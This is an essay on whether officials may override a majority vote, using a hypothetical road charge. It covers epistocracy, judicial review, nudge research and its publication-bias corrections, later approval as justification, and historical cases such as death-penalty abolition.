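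The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's requirement would rule out democracy along with every other plausible system, because reasonable people could object to any of them. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that majorities boss people too, but says some bosses are legitimate. He could add that under majority rule, no one has to accept that her neighbours are wiser than she is. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection doesn't apply to some forms of epistocracy, but defends the more modest conclusion that greater expertise doesn't necessarily justify greater authority.

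### The overrider's dilemma

Suppose the mayor sets aside the vote against the road charge because habit, upbringing and advertising shaped the opinions behind it. The same 100 people had elected her months earlier, by 52 votes to 48, with the same upbringings and after reading the same newspaper. Shaped opinions therefore give her no grounds to set aside the vote, because if they voided it, they would also void her election and her authority to override anyone.

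She can't avoid the problem by appointing someone else to decide, whether an engineer or an AI system, because the appointee's authority would come from hers. Waldron notices a similar difficulty for judges. Defenders of judges point out that elected politicians choose them, but the more a court's authority depends on elections, the weaker its claim to offer something that elections can't.

The mayor might reply that free driving shaped people's opinions about free driving but not about her. That is fair, and it may show that the autumn vote was poor evidence about road policy. But her right to govern never depended on her election being good evidence about who should be mayor. Nobody thinks she must resign if half her supporters voted for her party out of habit. She holds office because every resident had an equal say in the election, as they did in the vote on the charge.

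The mayor may have a simpler defence that doesn't depend on where voters' preferences came from. If the law leaves roads to her and the vote was only advisory, she can introduce the charge on her ordinary authority and face the voters at the next election. They may still think she was wrong to ignore them.

### Constitutional rights and expert knowledge

A constitution adopted long before the dispute doesn't avoid the dilemma if its authority comes from the people who ratified it, because laws and customs had shaped their opinions too. Waldron adds that a bill of rights seldom settles what citizens disagree about. They may all accept a right to free speech and still disagree about whether it covers spending on election campaigns. Judges who decide that question must interpret what citizens committed to, and may split five to four, whereas the crew who kept Ulysses tied to the mast only had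 to follow his orders.

Christiano has a better solution, because he derives the limits on a majority's authority from the same equality that gives it authority. On his view, a majority's decision loses its authority if it knowingly violates anyone's core democratic or liberal rights, even by barring one innocent citizen from an election or two. In *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, the political theorist Corey Brettschneider argues that such a decision keeps some democratic authority even when a court is right to overturn it. Christiano replies that if a democratic vote always carried some weight, it would sometimes outweigh a small but clear violation, and he thinks it never should. For him, whether courts should have the power to strike down such decisions depends on whether they reliably catch violations and leave other laws alone, and he isn't sure that American courts do.

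Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, argues that courts and legislatures should each be able to veto laws that might reasonably seem to violate fundamental rights. His argument doesn't depend on courts judging rights better than legislatures. If a legislature would pass 10 out of 100 proposals that violate rights, and a court would miss half of those, only five would become law. The court would also block some harmless laws, so the arrangement makes sense only if violating rights is worse than losing those laws.

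None of these arguments helps the mayor, since nobody has a fundamental right to a road charge. If exhaust fumes were bad enough to violate children's rights, she could appeal to those rights, but then it wouldn't matter why the 60 like driving.

Expertise is no easier to use as a basis for authority. According to *Authority and Expertise*, an expert's instructions are useful only if people can identify the expert and follow her more reliably than they could judge the question themselves. In a divided society, citizens may have no good reason to defer to experts, or may have reason to defer to different ones. If motorists trust the automobile club and cyclists trust a university department, neither institution has authority over the whole town.

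Experts' knowledge may be endogenous as well. Lucky (2019), in *Flawed Wisdom*, criticises defenders of epistocracy for treating knowledge as independent of politics. If past councils paid for forty years of traffic counts and never counted pedestrians, the town's engineers will know much more about driving than about walking. Their advice may still be the best available, but the same councils' decisions shaped both that advice and the opinions it is supposed to correct.

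### Fraud, censorship and control of the news

A failure in the voting procedure is a much better reason to set a result aside. If officials lose a box of ballots or let some people vote twice, residents don't have an equal say. A judge who cancels the vote for that reason doesn't have to explain why anyone voted as they did, and she should cancel it whichever side won. Waldron accepts that his case against judicial review fails where elections are badly compromised, or where prejudice isolates a minority from the rest of politics. But he warns that the courts may be no better in such a place, and that relying on them may make the legislature harder to reform.

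Censorship can deprive people of an equal say even if officials count every ballot correctly. Suppose the council forbids the newspaper to print the traffic forecast and closes one side's campaign office. Some residents then can't make their case, and others can't hear it. Christiano treats freedom of expression and association as part of public equality, so a vote without them lacks part of what gives a vote authority. The council has taken control of some of the causes of residents' opinions and stopped anyone from challenging it, though those opinions have no more causes than they would in a free town.

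Censorship also destroys the value of the vote as a judgement. A council that controls the facts residents share can make sure those facts mislead them. In the example with 101 voters, each would then have a 30 per cent chance of being right, and the majority would almost certainly be wrong.

The car-park company's advertisements are different, because the other side could reply to them. If the company were rich enough to buy every advertising space in town, residents would have a less equal chance to persuade one another, but there is no obvious point at which that inequality would void a vote.

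In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, citing undeclared campaign funding and manipulative online campaigning that had favoured the leading candidate. The ban on secret funding applies to every candidate, so a court can enforce it without judging anyone's opinions. It is much harder to show that online videos changed enough votes to affect the result. Romanians voted again in May 2025, after the authorities had barred the leader of the annulled round from standing.

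Showing that a vote is void doesn't give anyone else the right to decide. A council that hid the forecast would have an especially poor claim to choose the town's road policy, because it caused the defect it was complaining about. It should publish the forecast, let the campaign office reopen and hold the vote again.

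## Libertarian paternalism and the claim that influence cannot be avoided

Libertarian paternalism means steering people towards choices thought better for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) defended it in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*. They argued that people's preferences are often unclear and ill-formed, and that some default, framing or starting point will then influence what they choose. A planner might as well pick the one that makes them better off and make it easy to opt out.

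Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a canteen. Customers take more of whatever they reach first, and the manager has to put something first. She could arrange the food at random or to make the most money, but if she knows that the order affects what people eat, they suggest she put the fruit before the cake. Anyone who wants cake can still get it by walking a little further. In a shorter article of the same year, they say that whether to be paternalistic at all is a less interesting question than which paternalistic option to choose.

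### How much defaults and other nudges change

A default is what people get if they do nothing. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that started enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Employees hired earlier had to sign up, and 49 per cent of those hired in the year before the change had done so. Among those hired after the change, 86 per cent took part, though they could leave whenever they liked.

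The default also affected how people saved. The company put 3 per cent of an automatically enrolled employee's pay into a cautious fund unless she asked for something else. Most of these employees kept both settings, which few earlier recruits had chosen. Some would probably have saved more if the company had made them fill in a form. James Choi and colleagues (2024) estimated that in the long run automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 per cent of income, after allowing for people who change jobs and withdraw their money.

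Nudges in general seem to do much less than this. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 estimates from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average nudged person would do better than about 67 per cent of people who were not nudged. But researchers are more likely to publish a study if the nudge worked. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this bias and got 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of only 52 per cent. The table gives Maier and colleagues' estimates in standard deviations.

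| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, using each study's most precise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of their letter overstates some of these results. The last column contains weak evidence that nudges work on average, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence on structure undecided. Their corrected range for structure is 0.00 to 0.43, so defaults like those Madrian and Shea studied could still have a substantial average effect.

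Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the correction. About 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive, but the correction uses statistical models in which true effects are spread evenly around their average, which implies that a large number of nudges backfired and went unpublished. If most nudges instead do very little and a few do a lot, the published results could look much the same without so many missing failures. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37. Its criticism of the near-zero average is fair, but an official can't choose only nudges that will turn out well. If half of all nudges helped by 0.4 and half did harm by 0.4, the helpful ones would still average 0.4, but a nudge picked at random would have an average effect of zero.

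Governments' own trials are a better guide to the effects of letters and reminders. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full records of two nudge units in the United States, covering 126 trials and 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that take-up rose by 1.4 percentage points in those trials, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Almost none of the nudge-unit trials tested defaults, so the lower figure is no guide to how defaults affect pension enrolment.

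*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses and found that correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063. The data include financial incentives as well as nudges. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes another synthesis, of 14 meta-analyses of nudging, whose corrected average is indistinguishable from zero. That synthesis rated most of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality. So a planner can reasonably expect a good default to change what many people do, but she should test almost any other nudge before relying on it.

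### From unavoidable influence to deliberate direction

Anyone who designs a pension form has to decide what happens to people who leave it blank. Sunstein and Thaler are right that some influence is unavoidable here. But they also conclude that a form of paternalism is unavoidable, which doesn't follow, because an employer who picks the default by tossing a coin, or picks whichever is cheapest to run, influences her staff without acting on any view of their welfare.

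She could also rely on employees' own choices. Sunstein and Thaler suggest several rules for a planner who can't measure welfare directly: choose what most people would pick if they had to decide explicitly, choose the default that fewest people reject, or make everyone decide. None of these requires a theory of how much people ought to save. But making everyone decide burdens people who would rather not think about pensions, and the number who reject a default partly depends on how many never got round to opting out.

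Elections show that officials can respond to an unavoidable influence without using it to steer anyone. Some candidate's name has to come first on a ballot. Since 1975, California has ordered candidates' names by an alphabet drawn by lot, and in statewide races it rotates the names between districts. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) used this lottery to measure the effect of being listed first. They found that it helped all candidates in primaries and might have changed the winner in about 9 per cent of those they examined. If an election official knew this and listed first the candidate she honestly thought best, the fact that some name had to come first would be a weak defence.

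Choosing an arrangement at random isn't always right. If a canteen manager knows that one arrangement will lead several customers to eat something they are allergic to, she shouldn't toss a coin, because she knows what will harm them and that they would want her to prevent it. The claim that influence is unavoidable only answers the objection that she could leave them alone.

The argument that influence cannot be avoided gives even less support to many nudges. A form must have a default, but nobody has to text people about their diet or print a diseased lung on a cigarette packet.

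The argument also leaves open who should choose the starting point. A town can't avoid having some rule about driving, but it doesn't follow that the council should choose the one with the best effects. The residents could equally well choose the rule, and they did so when they voted on the road charge.

### What a planner would have to know

Sunstein and Thaler count a decision as poor if the person would have decided differently with complete information, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent's true preferences are supposed to appear once the errors are removed. They ask why anyone should expect to find such preferences. A man might take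 cake when he sees the cake first and fruit when he sees the fruit first. Even with perfect reasoning and complete knowledge of nutrition, he may still fancy whatever he sees first, and his reasoning would then contain no mistake for a planner to correct.

Some mistakes don't require an inner agent. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, discusses Douglas Bernheim's example of Norma, who prefers apples to pears but picks the wrong box and gets a pear. She would recognise her mistake as soon as she opened it. Sunstein compares help with such mistakes to a satnav, which takes drivers to a place they have chosen. The comparison fits the residents who have the wrong traffic forecast much better than it fits the man in the canteen, who had no preference until he saw the food.

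In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Sugden develops the criticism into an alternative. He argues that economists should address their advice to individuals, who may want opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their preferences are inconsistent. On this view the canteen should sell both cake and fruit, and the manager needs no opinion about which the man really prefers. A defender of nudges can reply that the manager still has to place one of them first.

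Idealised preferences may be a poor guide even when they exist. In *Informed Desire and the Ambitions of Libertarian Paternalism*, Mozaffar Qizilbash (2012) questions how far the notion of an informed desire can support Sunstein and Thaler's position. One difficulty is that a person with perfect self-control may need different things from the person the planner is trying to help. A heavy drinker might enjoy keeping a few good bottles at home if he had perfect self-control, but that is a bad reason to stock the actual drinker's cupboard. A planner can ask instead what the ideal version of him would advise the actual one to do, but then she needs to know the actual man's weaknesses as well as the ideal man's wishes.

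Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) and later in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), list what planners would have to find out, including people's true preferences, how strong each bias is, how biases interact, what people already do to control themselves, and how much all this varies. Suppose a woman would save 10 per cent of her pay if she thought clearly, but saves 9 because short-sightedness takes off 4 points and an exaggerated fear of poverty adds 3. A planner who has measured only the short-sightedness would add 4 points and push her up to 13 per cent, further from her own target than the 9 per cent she saved before.

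Sunstein usually answers that planners' mistakes are a reason to preserve the opt-out. In a defence of libertarian paternalism reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he calls government error "a strong reason for respecting freedom of choice". The woman can go back to 9 per cent. But defaults have large effects because many people never change them, as most of Madrian and Shea's new employees did not. The opt-out protects people who notice the error and act on it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* offers some evidence that others are safe too. It reports that nudges work better when people already wanted the option being promoted, and that disclosing a nudge makes no difference to its effect.

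### Freedom to make mistakes

In *Behavioral Law and Economics* (2012), Joshua Wright, a law professor, and Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, object instead to how Sunstein and Thaler measure liberty. They accept that Sunstein and Thaler's approach should be judged by whether it improves welfare while respecting liberty, but object that the pair measure liberty only by the options that remain. Drawing on Mill, Hayek and Sen, they distinguish a person's opportunities from the process by which she decides, and argue that freedom to err is valuable for both liberty and welfare. For example, a student who overspends in her first month at university may learn to budget. If the bank had quietly divided her money into weekly allowances that she could switch off, she would have had the same money but might never have learned to budget.

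That seems right about budgeting, where mistakes are cheap and frequent, but it is weaker for pensions. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) argues that people most need help with rare decisions whose results come late. Someone who discovers at 67 that she has saved too little can no longer apply the lesson.

Wright and Ginsburg also warn of a slippery slope, and point out that proposals based on behavioural research already include taxes and bans. Sunstein's position now depends less on people being able to opt out. In the blog defence he said libertarian paternalists would disapprove of New York's ban on trans fats in restaurants. In 2020 he wrote that a ban on trans fats can count as paternalism about means if it fits people's own ends. Such a ban may fit those ends, but it still prevents diners from choosing trans fats.

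Sunstein's 2020 article proposes a working presumption that regulators should respect people's self-regarding choices when these are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Regulators may still set the presumption aside if a choice would make someone's life go badly, for instance by killing them early in exchange for too little. Sunstein urges great caution, because reasonable people give different weight to safety, pleasure and money. This is more modest than claiming to know everyone's true preferences, but officials still decide which choices were informed enough, and may overrule even some of those.

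The presumption also covers only self-regarding choices. A vote on a road charge affects everyone who drives in the town or breathes its air. Because the presumption doesn't cover votes, a mayor can't justify correcting 60 ill-informed voters by saying that it has failed for them.

### Why nobody can opt out of a vote

If an employer enrols 100 people in a pension and 60 dislike it, those 60 can leave and the other 40 can stay. Leaving takes some effort, but nobody has to save. If the council introduces the road charge after 60 people have voted against it, all 60 have to live under it. A driver can pay or take the bus, but he lives under the charge either way. He could move to another town, but that is far harder than anything Sunstein and Thaler would call an easy way out.

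The opt-out is the main reason for calling the theory libertarian. It limits the harm from a planner's mistakes and lets people with unusual tastes choose something else. It also gives planners evidence about their choices, since an employer who sees 60 of 100 employees opt out has good reason to think she chose badly. A council that imposes the charge gets complaints instead, which it can always attribute to habit.

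As a partial substitute, councils can word the ballot question to favour one answer while leaving every voter free to choose the other. But voters who resist the nudge still have to live with its effect on the result. If favourable wording moves 11 of the 60 opponents, the remaining 49 have to pay the charge because of a nudge that didn't work on them. For this reason, election authorities try to remove such effects. In 2015, before the referendum on European Union membership, the British Electoral Commission advised against asking voters only whether the country should remain a member. It recommended a question that also mentioned leaving, and the government agreed.

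Local exemptions come closer to a real opt-out. The town might vote 60 to 40 against parking permits for residential streets, with the north opposing them by 45 to 5 and the south supporting them by 35 to 15. With no permits anywhere, 40 people have a rule they voted against, and with permits everywhere, 60 do. If each district follows its own majority, only 20 do. But the 15 southern opponents still can't opt out, and the method works only where the effects of a district's choice stay within that district. Exempting the opponents of a charge on driving into the centre would leave most of the traffic there.

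A law can also expire unless the legislature renews it, as the American federal ban on certain assault weapons did in 2004. An expiry date lets the community as a whole drop the law later, but it does not let individuals opt out now. It works as a default for legislators, because the law lapses if they do nothing. But in the town where living with the charge raises support to 58, the expiry date comes after the charge has changed people's minds. The council will renew it, and the 42 who still object will never have been able to opt out. Trial periods raise the same difficulty.

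### What public approval of nudges justifies

Sunstein has also studied whether people mind being nudged. *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), written with the German economist Lucia Reisch, reports nationally representative surveys in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Britain. The surveys described 15 interventions, such as calorie labels and automatic enrolment in green energy with a right to leave. Majorities generally approved of the kinds that democratic governments had adopted or were seriously considering. Support was markedly lower in Denmark and Hungary. People were also less keen on defaults that would take their money unless they objected, such as automatic donations to charity.

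These answers count against the claim that nudging offends most people's sense of freedom, but they don't show that people have thought about nudging as a method. David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers (2017) found that Americans judged nudges largely by the political aims they associated with them, and liked the same technique more when it served a cause they supported. Someone may approve of calorie labels mainly because they think other people eat too much.

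A government has a reasonable democratic case for adopting a default that a majority approves of and everyone else can opt out of. But the majority's approval doesn't show that the default is good for people, and after some years the default may have produced some of that approval. The minority also hasn't consented, and relies on the opt-out for protection. And if the approval of most citizens helps to justify a nudge, 60 votes against a road charge must also be some reason not to impose it.

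## Whether later approval justifies an earlier override

A mayor who introduces the road charge against the vote may say that residents will thank her in a year. If 58 of the 100 later support it, she can deny that she put her judgement above theirs, because they have tried the charge and judged it for themselves.

Defenders of nudges use a similar standard. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein propose that nudges should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein explains that he and Thaler wanted this standard to limit what paternalists may do, not to show that nudges aren't paternalistic.

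The standard is often easy to apply. In one of Sunstein's examples, Edna, a professor who has long meant to join her university's pension scheme, is glad when the university enrols her automatically. In another, Ted wishes he could stop smoking and finally does so because he can't bear the pictures on the packets. Both wanted the result beforehand and still want it afterwards.

Mary's case is harder because she likes and keeps whichever health plan is her default, whether it is cheap with limited cover or more expensive with better cover. She judges herself better off either way, so a planner can't use her judgement to choose the default. Sunstein accepts that the planner must then look directly at Mary's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, note that several critics see such cases as a serious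 obstacle to nudging.

Sunstein maintains that the standard still rules out some nudges. If an employer rearranges the canteen so that a woman eats salad, and she dislikes it, the nudge fails the standard. But the standard does little to limit a planner who can make people like the result. Sunstein himself recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that there may be no single later judgement to consult. In Sunstein's example, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing. Sunstein assumes Thomas will then be content, but Sugden points out that, shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Similarly, a survey about the road charge might get one answer in the week of the street market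 and another in the week the fines arrive.

Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said they did. Sugden objects that the question covered any issue, however small, and that it nudged respondents by first telling them that many people believe they have one. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. He cites a news report that the 2.7 million online users of a British betting firm were locking about 3,000 accounts a week with a button that temporarily shuts gamblers out. That is about one account in 900 each week, though people with weak self-control may also fail to press the button.

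### When the measure changes the judge

Some experiences change people far more than a new health plan does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that teach a person something she could not have known otherwise and also change her core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both.

In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, the American philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends and relatives have all done so already and say it is wonderful. Unlike him, they know what it is like, but they are judging it as vampires and he has to decide as a human. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the standard is indeterminate for such decisions, because people might be happy either way. They think a direct comparison of welfare might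 settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether two such different lives can be compared.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) imagines a man who slightly prefers not to have children. His government nudges him into adopting, he comes to love the child, and he is then glad of the nudge. If only his later judgement counts, the nudge was legitimate. Yet the government steered him towards something he didn't want, knowing that this would make him want it.

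The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines the same reasoning in private life, when people justify a choice by saying "I'll be glad I did it". In an example Pettigrew adapts from her, a woman has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and won't wish for a different one, so she will be glad she didn't wait. But that is a bad reason not to wait. Similarly, a man in the town who meets his wife on one of the new buses may always be glad of the road charge, but his gladness isn't evidence that it was good policy.

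Pettigrew shows that even approval both before and after a nudge isn't enough to justify it. Suppose another man scores life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will become unhappy and score them at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, so he would approve of a nudge to adopt at both times. But he would score his life at 12 with the child, and would have scored it at 120 without.

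A road charge rarely transforms anyone to this degree. A resident can visit a town that has one, and quieter streets will probably not change what she wants from life. So there is less reason to dismiss her earlier judgement as ignorant, and the main question is how much weight to give it against her later one.

### Weighing the two judgements

Take the residents who would change their minds. Before the charge, they score free driving 6 and the charge 3. After a year with it, they score free driving 4 and the charge 7. Let *w* be the weight of the later scores, so that the earlier ones have a weight of 1 − *w*:

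- Free driving scores 6(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 6 − 2*w*.
- The charge scores 3(1 − *w*) + 7*w* = 3 + 4*w*.

The charge wins if 3 + 4*w* is greater than 6 − 2*w*, which means that *w* must be more than one half.

The four scores measure how much these residents like each policy at each time, but they do not determine *w*, because they don't show how much each time should matter. Asking the residents doesn't settle it, since they may favour their earlier scores at the time and their later ones a year afterwards. Equal weights produce a tie, and choosing them is also a decision about how much each time matters. The mayor might weight the scores by how long residents hold them, since residents will live with the charge for decades. But then any lasting change in opinion towards the charge would justify the override, even if propaganda produced it.

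Even the threshold of one half depends on how the analyst calculates the totals. Pettigrew scores each outcome only by the opinions people would hold if it happened. Without the charge, these residents would presumably go on scoring free driving at 6, so the charge would win only if 3 + 4*w* exceeded 6, which requires *w* to be more than three quarters. An analyst could also keep the original method but double the later scores to 8 and 14, believing that people feel more strongly about rules they have lived under. The charge would then win if *w* were more than one third, even though nobody's order of preference had changed.

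Pettigrew's solution is to combine the scores of a person's past, present and future selves, using the weights that person gives them. He thinks people owe at least some weight to all their past and future selves, except those with morally abhorrent values, and may give more to those they identify with. A nudge is legitimate if the weighted scores favour it both before and after. In his example, the first man scores life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would score parenthood at 128 once he had a child. If he gives his present self three times the weight of his later one, the weighted score is 38 for parenthood and still 12 for life without children, so the nudge that had seemed illegitimate passes.

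This result is strange, and it hardly depends on the weights. Parenthood scores above 12 as long as the later self's weight exceeds one thirtieth. A measure that makes people enthusiastic enough will pass for almost anyone who gives the future any weight, and indoctrination can make people very enthusiastic. Pettigrew's exception for abhorrent values excludes fanatics, but not people whom a government has made harmlessly devoted to itself.

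Pettigrew adds a safeguard for people who haven't decided how much weight to give their later selves. The government then needs strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour the nudge. Otherwise, he argues, it would be shaping its citizens' ends, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. Few of the 60 opponents will have considered how much weight next year's opinions deserve. Pettigrew sets this standard for nudges, which people can resist, and it would be odd to set a lower one for a charge they have to pay.

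### Approval and refusal, before and after

The table sets out what people's answers support when someone asks them both before a measure and after they have lived with it.

| Before | After | What the answers support |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Introducing the measure and keeping it, unless it leaves people worse off anyway, like Pettigrew's unhappy parent |
| Yes | No | Introducing it, then repealing it |
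| No | Yes | Keeping it, but not having imposed it |
| No | No | Neither, so the case for it has to rest on something else, such as other people's rights |

The mayor hopes residents will come to support a charge they first rejected. Once 58 residents support the charge, anyone who wants to scrap it has to persuade them, so their approval is a good reason to keep it, but it doesn't show that the mayor was entitled to introduce it. If a man cuts down his neighbour's tree while she is on holiday, she may enjoy the extra light, forgive him and decide not to plant another tree, but he still had no right to cut it down.

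The law sometimes lets later approval authorise an earlier act. If an employee signs a contract without authority, her employer can adopt it afterwards, and courts then generally treat it as authorised from the start. But the employer can also reject it, and he adopts it only for himself. By the same rule, the 58 can't adopt the charge on behalf of the other 42.

The figure of 58 also overstates how many people the mayor has won over, because it includes those who wanted the charge all along. Perhaps only 18 of the 60 people she overrode (30 per cent) now approve.

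Some of those 18 may like the charge and still resent how the mayor introduced it. Pettigrew makes this point about nudges. Someone who values making her own decisions may be glad of what she chose but not of being nudged into it, so he thinks the test must cover both. Anyone surveying the town would need to ask residents whether they like the charge and whether they are glad the mayor ignored the vote.

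The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave later approval a larger role, but mainly for children. His 1972 essay *Paternalism* described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see their wisdom, and called this future-oriented consent. A mother who makes her six-year-old brush his teeth is betting that he will be grateful at thirty. Her bet is reasonable because he can't yet weigh toothache in middle age against ten more minutes of play, and somebody has to decide for him. The 60 opponents are adults who have already weighed the matter. For adults, Dworkin looked instead to what fully rational people would agree to in advance, as insurance against their own irrational moments. Unlike Ulysses, the residents who voted against the charge had not agreed in advance to be overridden.

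### When later approval counts

Later approval can be a poor reason even for keeping a measure. Residents may approve of the charge because the council has told them only good things about it. They may have given up objecting because objecting never worked. Or they may have got used to the charge, as they had got used to free driving. Each possibility suggests a condition that approval should meet before it counts for much.

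People must be free to criticise the charge. If the newspaper can't print complaints and opponents can't campaign for repeal, residents won't hear the case against it, and nobody can tell whether those who stay silent support it.

Residents must also have a real chance of reversing the charge. A man who thinks it is permanent has little reason to keep telling pollsters that he hates it, but he may speak up if the town is about to vote on repeal. Repeal has to be practical too. If the council has sold the car parks to developers, residents may vote to keep the charge only because they would have nowhere to park without it. Researchers could ask them whether they would introduce it again if the car parks were still there.

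The people who approve should have experienced both policies. Someone who moved to the town last month knows only the charge, just as most of the 60 knew only free driving when they voted. Even residents who have experienced both may approve out of habit, since the charge is more recent. The council could test this by suspending the charge for a few months. If support falls from 58 to 45 during the suspension, some residents probably just favour whatever is in force. If it stays near 58, habit is a less likely explanation.

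Finally, the approval should not come from persuasion by whoever imposed the measure. The council may publish traffic counts that anyone can check. But if it spends public money on a year of advertisements promoting the charge, it can't cite the resulting support as proof that it was right to ignore the vote. The same advertising by a cyclists' club weakens the justification less, because the club didn't impose the charge and motorists can answer it on fairly equal terms.

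Few real measures will meet all these conditions, so it makes sense to give later approval more weight the closer a measure comes to meeting them. A mayor who hopes for vindication also has a motive to weaken the conditions, for instance by making repeal expensive. Even when every condition is met, approval of the charge does not amount to permission to have imposed it.

### Predicted approval

When the mayor introduces the charge, nobody has lived with it yet, so she can only predict whether people will come to approve of it. If later approval made her decision right, two mayors could make the same decision on the same evidence, and one would have acted rightly and the other wrongly because of what happened a year later.

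The mayor's prediction may be better than the residents'. In his 2020 article, Sunstein points out that choosers have to predict how an option will affect them, which takes more than knowing how they feel now. Outsiders sometimes know much more, especially on technical questions. For example, the mayor may have data from ten towns with road charges, while a resident who dreads the first bill has no such evidence to go on.

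Pettigrew also defends using what similar people have wanted to predict what someone would want. Some would object that this treats citizens as if their characteristics determined their ends. He answers that anyone can predict that a person choosing between an hour of pleasure and an hour of pain will choose pleasure, and that the person is still perfectly free. But nobody in his example has asked for the pain, whereas the mayor is acting on a prediction about people who have already given the opposite answer.

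Predicted approval is therefore a weaker justification than actual approval. It can't meet the condition about experience, because the residents haven't yet lived with the charge. The forecast may also be wrong. If similar forecasts have missed by up to 10 points, actual approval after a forecast of 58% could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, and at 48% the mayor would have overridden a majority for a charge that only a minority came to approve. She may also have commissioned three forecasts and quoted the most favorable.

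A forecast is most useful before the vote, when residents can check it and take it into account. Some may then support the charge because they expect to like it. Others may believe the forecast and still vote no. For example, a woman who has driven to her mother's house every Sunday for twenty years may accept that she would get used to going less often, but not want to become someone who doesn't mind seeing her mother less.

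## What happened when governments acted against majority opinion or asked again

In the hypothetical town, support for the road charge is assumed to rise to 58. Real governments that defied majority opinion had no guarantee that it would shift. The public came to support some of them within months, while others waited decades or gave up.

### Ending the death penalty

Britain carried out its last executions in 1964. A year later MPs voted 200 to 98 to suspend the death penalty for murder. Parliament and the public had long disagreed on the issue, according to BBC News' *Support for death penalty drops below 50% for the first time*. The suspension would have lapsed after five years, but Parliament made it permanent in 1969 without ever holding a referendum.

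When interviewers for the British Social Attitudes survey first asked about capital punishment in 1986, 74 per cent of people agreed that "for some crimes, the death penalty is the most appropriate sentence", according to The Conversation's *Support for the death penalty drops to lowest recorded level in Britain*. *For the first time ever, most British people do not support the death penalty* (Stone, 2015) reports that the figure was still 74 per cent in 1993. It first fell below half, to 48 per cent, in the results published in 2015. If living without executions persuades people that they are unnecessary, it did so very slowly in Britain.

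The fall may have had little to do with the law. The United States kept the death penalty, yet Gallup found that American support for executing murderers fell from 80 per cent in 1994 to 53 per cent in 2024. The comparison is crude, because several American states abolished the penalty in those years, but it suggests that something the two countries shared, such as falling murder rates or well-publicised wrongful convictions, could explain much of the fall.

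The answers also depend on the crime. AMSR's *Is support for capital punishment growing* cites a January 2022 YouGov poll in which 40 per cent wanted the death penalty back, but 55 per cent wanted it for multiple murders. Someone who would execute only terrorists agrees with the statement about "some crimes" but might still vote against restoring hanging for murder. One of the few comparisons with the years before abolition is about people who kill police officers. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, 70 per cent of Britons favoured executing them in 1960 and 49 per cent did about four decades after abolition, though different companies ran the two polls.

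Before France's 1981 presidential election, François Mitterrand said on television that he opposed the death penalty and knew most voters disagreed. He won, and parliament abolished the death penalty that autumn, when about 62 per cent of the public wanted to keep it. Support for bringing it back later fell below half, but after nearly forty years there was still no settled majority for abolition. The polling company Ipsos measured support for bringing the death penalty back at 44 per cent in 2019 and 55 per cent in 2020.

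Mitterrand and the British MPs overrode majority opinion on the death penalty because they thought the state should not kill people. That argument doesn't depend on whether the public secretly agrees or will agree one day. Mitterrand also had the advantage of having told voters his view before they elected him.

### Same-sex marriage in the American states

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry. The ruling was in line with national opinion, since about 60 per cent of Americans already supported same-sex marriage, according to Gallup. But it overrode majorities in about 30 states, where voters had approved constitutional bans.

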